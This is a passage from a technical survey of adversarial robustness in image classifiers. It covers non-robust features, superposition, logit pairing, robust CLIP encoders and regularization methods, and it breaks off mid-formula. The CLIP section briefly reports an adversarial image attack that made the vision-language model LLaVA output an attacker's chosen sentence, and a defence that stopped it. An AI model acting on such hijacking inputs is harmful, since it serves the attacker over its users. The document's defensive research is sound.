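Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y·φ(x) ] ≥ ρ

and γ-robustly useful if

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

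For a linear feature with weights w, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers y·φ by ε‖w‖₁ on every image, which reduces the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε‖w‖₁. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a feature with ‖w‖₁ = 10 keeps a usefulness of 0.19, while one with ‖w‖₁ = 30 falls to −0.44. Unlike Wang, Gao and Qi's definition of "unnecessary features", this definition accounts for how far the attacker can move the feature.

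The definition is also very permissive. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Given a robust feature, we can define a function that agrees with it on every image that occurs but has the opposite sign at nearby points that never occur. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructs another example by adding a fragile, useless pattern to a robust, useful one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, though only its robust part predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow such features and rely on their experiments to rule them out.

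### Robust representations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, extend the definitions from single features to whole representations. (The "decoder" in their title is a generator.) A representation is useful if some decoder h makes h(g(x)) a useful feature. It is robust if some decoder keeps it useful under attack:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·h(g(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

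If the decoder outputs only +1 or −1, the left side equals 2 × (robust accuracy) − 1, so the condition requires more than half of the predictions to stay correct under attack. With other decoders, the size of γ means little, because multiplying the output by ten also multiplies γ by ten.

Because the definition allows any decoder, an invertible change of coordinates can't make a robust representation non-robust. Allowing any decoder also means that one robust part makes the whole representation robust, however many fragile features it contains. Even the unprocessed image is a robust representation whenever a robust classifier exists. If an encoder is robust in this sense, some head could use its features to classify robustly, but the head it currently has may not be robust.

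### A vote among seven features

A small example by Wang and colleagues shows how much the head can matter. Each input has seven independent features. The first four have size 0.01 and the last three have size 1. Each feature's sign matches the sign of the label with probability 0.8. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02.

The most accurate classifier on clean inputs divides each feature by its size and adds up the results, which amounts to a majority vote. It is wrong if at least four of the seven features are wrong:

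35(0.2)⁴(0.8)³ + 21(0.2)⁵(0.8)² + 7(0.2)⁶(0.8) + (0.2)⁷ = 0.033

A vote among all seven features is 96.7% accurate. A vote among the last three is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3(0.2)²(0.8) + (0.2)³ = 0.104, so it is 89.6% accurate. The paper gives 94.4% and 88% because its calculation counts the ways to choose four wrong features out of seven, or two out of three, but leaves out the probability that the remaining features are right.

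Under attack, the seven-feature vote is always wrong. The attacker can shift each small feature by 0.02, which is 2 after rescaling, and each large one by 0.02. This lowers the total, which is at most 7, by 8.06. The three-feature vote keeps its 89.6% accuracy, because a shift of 0.02 can't change the sign of a feature of size 1. So the same seven-entry representation has a robust accuracy of 0% with one head and 89.6% with another. The first four entries alone form a non-robust representation, because the attacker can set them all to zero, and then no decoder can do better than chance.

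All seven features have the same usefulness, 0.6, so nothing in the clean data favours the last three. Ignoring the fragile four costs 7.1 points of clean accuracy. (How general this trade-off is belongs to the later section on limits.)

Wang and colleagues tried to keep both kinds of feature in a real network by training two encoders, one for robust features and one for fragile ones. When an attack turned a cat into a "dog", they trained the robust encoder's representation to predict "cat" and the fragile encoder's to predict "dog". On CIFAR-10, the better-separated of their two versions had a clean accuracy of 94.1% with both representations, 88.7% with only the robust one and 93.7% with only the fragile one. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 39.9% with the robust representation alone, the same as their adversarially trained baseline, and fell to zero with the fragile one alone.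 They also tried to detect attacks by flagging any image on which the two representations disagreed. This correctly identified 68.8% of images as clean or attacked in a test set split evenly between the two, where guessing would give 50%. They did not test an adaptive attack designed to make the representations agree.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful fragile features by training a network only on those features. For each training image, they picked a wrong target class and used PGD to find a small change, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made a standard ResNet-50 predict that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. The new labels look wrong to a person. For example, a picture that still looks like a cat may be labelled "dog".

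They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other, every image of a class got the label of the next class in the list. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
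| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equally common and guessing scores 10%. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs, into nine.

The shifted version is the stricter test. In it, pictures that look like cats to a person are labelled "dog", so a network that learned the visible content would label new cats as dogs. The trained network's predictions matched the shifted label for only 16.2% of test images and the true label for 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, 65.5% of predictions matched the shifted label and 5.8% the true one. A robust network apparently has few fragile features for PGD to add to the images.

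In a companion experiment, they removed fragile features from the training images. For each image, they started from an unrelated one and changed it until an adversarially trained encoder gave it nearly the same representation as the original. (The section on standard and robust networks discusses what such inversion reveals.) Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Robust accuracy at the same budget was 4.5% after ordinary training on the originals and 82.5% after adversarial training on them. Attacking networks trained on the new images with up to 2,500 PGD steps hardly lowered their robust accuracy.

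### Objections and replies

The accuracy obtained with random targets may come partly from robust features, because PGD can also strengthen these slightly in the direction of the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features that are provably robust on CIFAR-10. A classifier that used only these features and trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with 88%, which is the ImageNet figure. The correct figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for more than a third of the accuracy, and non-linear features might reveal more. With shifted targets, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the shifted-target result.

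Nakkiran raised a different objection, that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. To find them, he minimised

L(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The second term keeps the other networks correct, so the change has to exploit something peculiar to f. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with a ResNet-18, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. All figures are in per cent:

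| Attack | Success on f | Same attack on a new network | After training: matches true label | After training: matches shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His examples fool f almost every time, but they rarely fool another network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes.

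Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

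In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, so removing overfitting and other defects won't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of transfer, since the attacks that carry no useful features are also the ones that don't fool other networks. As related evidence, their original paper reports that, among five architectures, those that learned better from the shifted-label images were fooled more often by adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50.

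I find this reply convincing as evidence that the fragile features exist. Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks trained on the shifted labels favour these features over the visible ones, though this depends on the attack. It holds for their ℓ2 experiment and, narrowly, for Nakkiran's, but under his ℓ∞ PGD attack the new network matched the visible content far more often (40.4% against 23.7%).

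They also answer Eric Wallace, who suggested that the new network might be distilling the old one. They note that weights can't be copied between different architectures, and that copying features is what they had already proposed. A copy of the old network's features would be useful on clean images only if the original features were.

### Fragility in the geometry of the data

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features exist but not why encoders rely on them. One explanation starts with the distances between images. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), Garg, Sharan, Zhang and Valiant build a graph with one node per image and join two images if they are closer than a threshold. A feature assigns a number vᵢ to each node, and a robust feature should give neighbours similar numbers. The total disagreement is

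vᵀLv = Σ over joined pairs (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where L is the graph's Laplacian matrix. A constant feature has no disagreement but is useless. Among features with mean zero and length 1, the one with the least disagreement is the second eigenvector of L, and its disagreement equals the second-smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose 100 images form two tight groups of 50 with a single link between them. A feature equal to 0.1 on one group and −0.1 on the other has a disagreement of 0.2² = 0.04, so the data support a very robust feature. If the second eigenvalue were large, every feature that varies across the dataset would have to change sharply between some neighbours, no matter which network computed it.

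The graph doesn't involve labels, so it can't explain why a classifier would pass over a robust feature for a fragile one. A model by Ilyas and colleagues does. Two Gaussian classes have centres μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate linear weights are Σ⁻¹μ, which are large in any direction where the data vary little, even if an attacker can easily move the input that way. For small budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, robust training replaces Σ by

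½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

where λ tends to fall as the budget grows. In the earlier example with equal means and variances of 2 and 0.2, standard training gives the second input ten times the weight of the first. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become 2.20 and 0.37, and the ratio of the weights falls to 5.9.

### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features respond to small pieces of recognisable patterns, rather than being accidents of the dataset unrelated to anything a person sees. A unit that responds to the texture of a dog's nose is predictive and easy to disturb, but the texture appears as part of a whole visible dog. The researchers describe such features as entangled with robust ones.

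To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that only fragile features were useful, then tested them on images reconstructed from a robust encoder, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature came from unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance.

With random targets, the networks scored 21% to 23% on the CIFAR-10 images from robust encoders, which Goh's leakage could explain. With shifted targets, which rule out leakage, they scored 11.1% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues point out that these scores understate the effect, because any robust features the networks had learned would push them below 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the shifted-target networks scored 22% to 24%, against a stated chance level of 11%. But if that test set kept ImageNet's proportions,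 more than half of its images would show dogs, and a network biased towards answering "dog" could beat 11% without recognising anything.

Their second prediction had more support. If robust features are tied to patterns that every network learns, adversarial examples made on a slightly robust network should transfer better than those made on a standard one. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class hardly transferred from a standard ResNet-50, but transferred far more often from one trained with an ℓ2 budget of about 1/16. However, larger training budgets eventually reduced the success of untargeted attacks.

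### Units that mix features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trace the problem to the encoder's individual units. In their theory of feature purification, ordinary training leaves each unit responding to a mixture of features, and adversarial training narrows this to one or a few. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, reach a similar result by comparing optimal solutions instead of following the course of training.

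In this model, the input is x = Ms + noise, where s is a list of d signals, most of them zero, and M is a rotation. A hidden unit with weights w outputs w·x if |w·x| reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. The threshold blocks the noise, and it also blocks an attack on an absent signal if the unit responds only to that signal. If the unit also responds to a signal that is present, it is already active, so the attack gets through.

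Suppose a network outputs the sum of 1,000 signals, ten of which are present. With one signal per unit, an ℓ2 attack of length ε can change the output by ε√10, or about 3.2ε. If each unit instead combines a fixed group of five signals, and the ten present signals are in different groups, the attack can act on 50 signals and change the output by ε√50, or about 7.1ε. Both networks give the same output on clean inputs, because the absent signals contribute nothing, so only adversarial training favours the first. Xing and colleagues prove that in a nearly optimal adversarially trained network, only a vanishing share of units respond to more than one signal.

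The threshold is essential because in a purely linear layer every unit is always active, so the attacker can use all 1,000 signals however the units mix them.

Xing and colleagues extend the result to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels to tell whether two inputs are versions of the same thing. In this setting, purification comes almost entirely from pairs that don't match. They also show that if pretraining purifies the units completely, a head trained only on clean data is robust, which would explain how robustness carries over from a pretrained encoder to new tasks. Nern and colleagues' experiments fit this only partly, since robustness carried over to some new tasks but disappeared on others.

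### More features than dimensions

An encoder may have no choice but to mix features if it represents more of them than it has dimensions. This is superposition. Each feature j has a direction vⱼ in the representation, which is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' strengths aⱼ. Reading off feature j by projecting onto a unit-length vⱼ gives

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The second term is interference from other features. On normal inputs, few features are present at once, so interference stays small and the network can suppress it with a threshold. But an attacker can activate many features together.

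If feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.2 each, and each input value drives one feature, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift the reading of j by ε(1 + 100 × 0.2), 21 times as far as it could without overlap. For an ℓ2 attack, the factor is √(1 + 100 × 0.04), or about 2.2.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated adversarial attacks on small networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated and extended this work with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rare the features were, since networks pack in more features when few occur together. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 under attacks like those in the 2022 paper. Adversarial training reduced superposition,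 and average interference between features in one non-robust network was twice that in its robust counterpart.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that vulnerability depends on how the overlapping features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted.

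Nobody can count the true features of a real classifier, so the researchers estimated superposition in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the representations of more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training might also confine the representation to fewer dimensions. Almost any compression method would then reconstruct it better, and they report no comparison with a simpler method.

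They also found that PGD images activated an average of 351 of the autoencoder's features in the last block, compared with 126 for clean images. This is consistent with an attack through interference, though describing any unusual representation might take more features.

Stevinson and colleagues could measure superposition directly in their small synthetic networks. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, whether attacks transferred between networks depended on how the networks had arranged the classes. When the inputs for different classes were independent, each network learned its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

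They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the head. For each successful attack, they looked at the classes other than the old and new ones. They measured how much the attack changed each class's score and how much that class's weight vector overlapped with the direction from the old class to the new one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two measures was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

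Any successful attack would produce part of this pattern. To first order, the push on each class is its weight vector times the change in the representation, so the correlation mainly measures whether the representation moves from the old class towards the new one. A successful attack must move it at least partly that way, and in two dimensions there are few other directions. A random direction that meets this requirement has an average cosine similarity with the ideal one of about 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.26 in 10, 0.18 in 20 and 0.08 in 100. Against this rough benchmark, the CIFAR-10 results are unimpressive and their decline with width is expected, but the CIFAR-100 correlations are well above it.

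The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related criticism that the formula for the best attack doesn't by itself show that superposition is the source of vulnerability, and that the tests on deep networks rely on the head's weights instead of features recovered from inside the encoder. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

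### Predictions that differ

The explanations are compatible, and more than one may apply to the same network. Each still implies something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral structure | The images and the distance measure alone limit how robust any varying feature can be | Proved, but the classifier experiments above don't measure it |
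| Entanglement | Networks trained on fragile features can recognise images that contain only robust ones | Weak support on CIFAR-10 |
| Purification | Clean training mixes features even when there are enough units to keep them apart | Proved for two-layer networks |
| Superposition | Vulnerability falls once every feature has its own dimension | Confirmed in synthetic networks |

The explanations in the last two rows imply different effects from widening a layer. The model of Xing and colleagues already has far more units than signals, so adding units wouldn't stop clean training from mixing the signals. If a shortage of dimensions causes the mixing, adding enough dimensions should reduce it.

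An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and still has almost no robustness to perturbations of size 2/255, so crowding among class directions can't be the main cause of its vulnerability. But its inner layers may represent thousands of features, and training can leave a wide layer using only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, out of 384. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition in a real classifier without changing its data or training, but Gorton and Lewis say that no method exists for this.

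## Training penalties on the representation

An attack cannot change a label if the encoder sensitivity S(x) is smaller than the decoder margin m(x). This suggests adding a term to the training loss that makes S smaller or m larger. Researchers have tried many such terms since 2018, and several seemed very effective until tested with stronger attacks.

### Logit pairing

One of the simplest penalties acts on the class scores, which researchers also call logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. Writing s(x) for the vector of class scores, the loss is

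L(s(x), y) + λ‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖²

At each training step, PGD finds a perturbation δ for every image, and the network computes scores for the clean and perturbed versions. The trainer then updates the weights to classify the clean image correctly and to reduce a penalty, the squared difference between the two sets of scores. If we cut the classifier after its last layer, the scores are the representation, so the penalty measures its squared movement and targets S.

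Training can also reduce this penalty without making the network more robust. If s = γu for some scale γ, the penalty is γ²‖u(x + δ) − u(x)‖², so shrinking γ lowers the penalty without changing the predicted labels. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) uses this rescaling to argue that logit pairing works partly by penalising the size of the scores.

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and their final attack used up to 1,000 steps. Kannan and colleagues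 acknowledged the result but said that their figures came from other, unreleased models.

Engstrom and colleagues point out two differences between this loss and adversarial training. The loss's classification term uses clean images instead of attacked ones. The implementation also trained against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, which are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

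Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two cheaper variants as well. Logit squeezing penalises large scores, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of different clean images. Neither needs adversarial examples during training. These are the accuracies on MNIST in per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3:

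| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 |
| Half the images adversarial | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| Half adversarial, with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| All images adversarial | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| All adversarial, with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 |

The variants that needed less compute made the loss surface around each image bumpy, so PGD usually got stuck unless it happened to start in a good place. Adversarial pairing raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points in one comparison and lowered it by 2.3 in the other. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about one point, so these results show little sign of a consistent benefit. Results on CIFAR-10 were similarly mixed. With a budget of 16/255, pairing raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% when half the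 training images were adversarial, and lowered it from 6.7% to 6.4% when all of them were.

Feature scattering, a related defence by Zhang and Wang (2019), also did badly under stronger attacks. It trains on perturbations that move a whole batch of representations as far as possible from the clean batch. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.6%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which lowered this to 36.64%. Of the 49 networks in this comparison, 13 lost more than ten points from their published accuracy.

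### Robust CLIP encoders

A distance penalty can be harder to satisfy by shrinking the representation if it uses a fixed reference point. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with a method called FARE, which produced the encoder in the nearest-ellipsoid classifier. Let g₀ be the original CLIP image encoder, which stays frozen, and g the copy being trained. The loss for one image is

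L_FARE(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖²

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves g's representation of the image farthest from the original encoder's representation of the clean image, and training updates g to reduce that distance. The method needs no labels or text. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

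This loss limits the encoder sensitivity directly. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so g(x) is also within √L_FARE of g₀(x), and the triangle inequality gives

S(x) ≤ 2√L_FARE(x)

The loss also protects CLIP's existing decoders. CLIP can classify images into classes it was never trained to label. It encodes a prompt such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that changing an image's representation from g₀(x) to g(x) changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖/‖g₀(x)‖. The same inequality holds for an attacked image, so each similarity stays within 2√L_FARE/‖g₀(x)‖ of its original clean value. The attack therefore can't change the label if the original gap between the top two similarities is more than twice that bound. For a representation of length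 10 and √L_FARE = 0.1, the gap must exceed 0.04. In practice, PGD only estimates the maximum in L_FARE, so the computed bound doesn't certify the label.

The main alternative is TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text-based decoder and the ImageNet class names. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with it. First, it fits the encoder to one fixed set of class names, which can distort the representations of other classes. Second, its loss depends only on cosine similarity, so training can freely change the length of a representation, which many systems built on CLIP use.

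These are the accuracies in per cent for encoders trained at 4/255, under the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The first three columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet:

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 75.2 | 44.3 |
| FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

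TeCoA is far more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained with. On the other datasets, FARE has much better clean accuracy and about the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Its half-point lead in average robust accuracy comes almost entirely from PCAM, a tumour-detection task with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images, which is no better than guessing, and its 50.2% under attack probably means it gives nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, the average robust accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points.

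FARE's stronger advantage is that other systems can use the new encoder without retraining. LLaVA, for example, is a language model that receives images through CLIP. An attack with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 steps made the original LLaVA produce the attacker's exact sentence for all 150 combinations of image and sentence. The same attack never succeeded when LLaVA used the FARE encoder.

### Successors to FARE

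Later methods mostly bring text back into the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the image encoder with text and aims to improve that text's quality. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to keep attacked images close to varied descriptions written by another model. When this method and FARE were both trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, FARE had the highest clean accuracy, but the new method surpassed it by 17.46% in average zero-shot robustness at 1/255. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains separate encoders based on the TeCoA and FARE objectives and aligns their representations with those of a third encoder.

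*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP further on its original task, matching web images with their captions, but attacks the images first. A medium-sized CLIP encoder reached 56.07% accuracy on clean images and 33.62% under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets. The same loss gave no improvement with ImageNet images and class names instead of web data, so the gain depends on the data as well as the loss.

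FARE's results depend heavily on its training. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that a FARE encoder trained on Tiny ImageNet at 4/255 had only 0.62% accuracy on a flower dataset under ten-step PGD with the same budget. Schlarmann and colleagues' large encoder, trained on the full ImageNet, had 12.5% accuracy on flowers under a stronger attack.

How adversarial training compares with FARE also depends on the size of the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models with very large adversarially trained encoders did better than models with FARE under attacks at 4/255, while a model with a smaller adversarially trained encoder did worse.

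### When invariance conflicts with accuracy

If a penalty pulls the clean and attacked representations together, either one can move. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, started from a loss that classifies both versions of an image and penalises the distance between their representations:

αL(f(x′), y) + βL(f(x), y) + γ·dist(g(x), g(x′)), where x′ = x + δ

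For over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the distance term pointed in the opposite direction to that of the classification terms, so a step that reduced the distance made classification worse.

The conflict comes from the part of the gradient that moves the clean representation, g(x), towards the attacked one, g(x′). An attacked representation may already resemble another class, and moving the clean one towards it makes the classes harder to separate. Treating g(x) as a constant in the distance term, which is called a stop-gradient, means that the term moves only g(x′). This removed most of the conflict.

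Waseda and colleagues found a second problem in batch normalisation, which rescales each activation using the mean and variance of the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, and a shared layer uses a mixture that suits neither. They therefore gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers during training and kept only the layers for attacked images afterwards. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

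| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple distance penalty | 82.93 | 46.50 | 86.25 | 41.17 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 86.60 | 42.04 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 87.13 | 47.31 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 88.27 | 47.98 |

Removing the conflict made little difference by itself and slightly lowered both figures on the ResNet-18. Separate normalisation accounts for most of the gain in robustness on the WideResNet, a larger network. When Waseda and colleagues tested the final ResNet-18 using the normalisation layers for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

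The full method adds a small network that predicts g(x) from g(x′) and applies the penalty at several late layers. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.82% accuracy on clean images and 49.02% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training reached 83.77% and 42.42%, while TRADES, a common variant that penalises differences between the class probabilities for x and x′, reached 81.25% and 48.54%. On CIFAR-100, the full method raised clean accuracy by nearly 12 points over ordinary adversarial training and robust accuracy by about 4.

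Greater invariance doesn't explain these gains. The average cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations was 0.9450 with the full method and 0.9423 with ordinary adversarial training. The simple penalty gave the highest similarity, 0.9985, but lower robust accuracy than the full method. This fits the condition S(x) < m(x), since a penalty that draws all representations together reduces the margin m(x) as well as the movement S(x).

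### Latent adversarial training

Another approach perturbs the representation during training so that the decoder learns to tolerate the movement. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, noticed that the later layers of an adversarially trained network are easy to fool when an attacker perturbs their input directly. They called their remedy latent adversarial training. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats these steps for each batch:

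1. Run PGD on the images and compute the loss on the attacked images, J_input.
2. Measure how far input attacks move the representation at a chosen layer, and set the latent budget in proportion to the average.
3. Run PGD on g(x) within that budget and compute the decoder's loss on the result, J_latent.
4. Update the weights to reduce ωJ_input + (1 − ω)J_latent.

The method trains the decoder to be less sensitive because this lowers the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In terms of the condition, it is meant to raise m(x) to at least the typical value of S(x). Tying the budget to the measured movement also avoids a problem that Goodfellow and colleagues encountered when their networks made fixed-size perturbations harmless by enlarging the activations. However, PGD can choose points in the latent ball that no image produces, so some of the training teaches the decoder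 to resist inputs it can never receive.

On CIFAR-10, two passes through the data raised accuracy under 100-step PGD to 53.04%. Two more passes of ordinary adversarial training gave 46.19%, and adding random noise to the representation gave 46.41%. The direction of the perturbation to the representation therefore mattered, as it does for perturbations of the image. AutoAttack later lowered accuracy to 49.12%, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Most of the reported gain remained under this stronger attack, which is unusual for the methods in this section.

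Kumari and colleagues also used the idea in an attack that finds a perturbation of the representation that changes the label, then searches for an image perturbation that reproduces it. On CIFAR-10, this attack was about as strong as ten-step PGD. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs several inner layers to make fast adversarial training more reliable. Each perturbation follows the sign of the loss gradient at its own layer.

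### Robustness adapters

In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use perturbed representations to train a small adapter module inside a large pretrained network. They perturb the output of an early layer using PGD, with a step size proportional to the layer's average activation. The adapter sits at a later layer and splits the representation there into a robust part r and a fragile part n.

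Two classifiers guide the split. Given an attacked representation, one must predict the true label from r, and the other must predict the network's wrong label from n. Wang and colleagues trained their robust and fragile encoders in a similar way. A triplet loss also pulls the robust parts of the clean and attacked representations, r and r′, together and pushes r away from the fragile part:

max( ‖r − r′‖² − ‖r − n‖² + τ, 0 )

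A second copy of this term uses the fragile part of the attacked representation. After training, the network keeps only the part of the adapter that produces r. If the rest of the network stays frozen, a training batch takes 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.86 seconds for ordinary adversarial training.

The paper's most striking results assume that the attacker knows the original network but not the adapter. Under this assumption, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 93% under AutoAttack, even though the original network has no defence. In one version, accuracy is 97.9% under PGD but 94.3% on clean images. A robust classifier shouldn't be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, so the adapter has probably learned to recognise traces of the attack.

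When the attacker knows the whole system, an undefended network with Wu and colleagues' adapter has only 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adapter raises robust accuracy from 48.4% to 51.6% on an adversarially trained network, and from 67.9% to 72.2% on a stronger network trained with synthetic images. It therefore improves encoders that are already robust but can't make an undefended one robust. As with MeanSparse, even these improvements need testing with an attack designed for the defence.

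### Spectral penalties

A spectral penalty limits how much the encoder can amplify any change to the input, and it doesn't require adversarial examples. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives such a penalty from a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Suppose the decoder is linear, x has the correct label c, and a perturbation δ changes it to k. Leaving out the biases, the gap between the two scores is

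G(x) = (w_c − w_k)·g(x)

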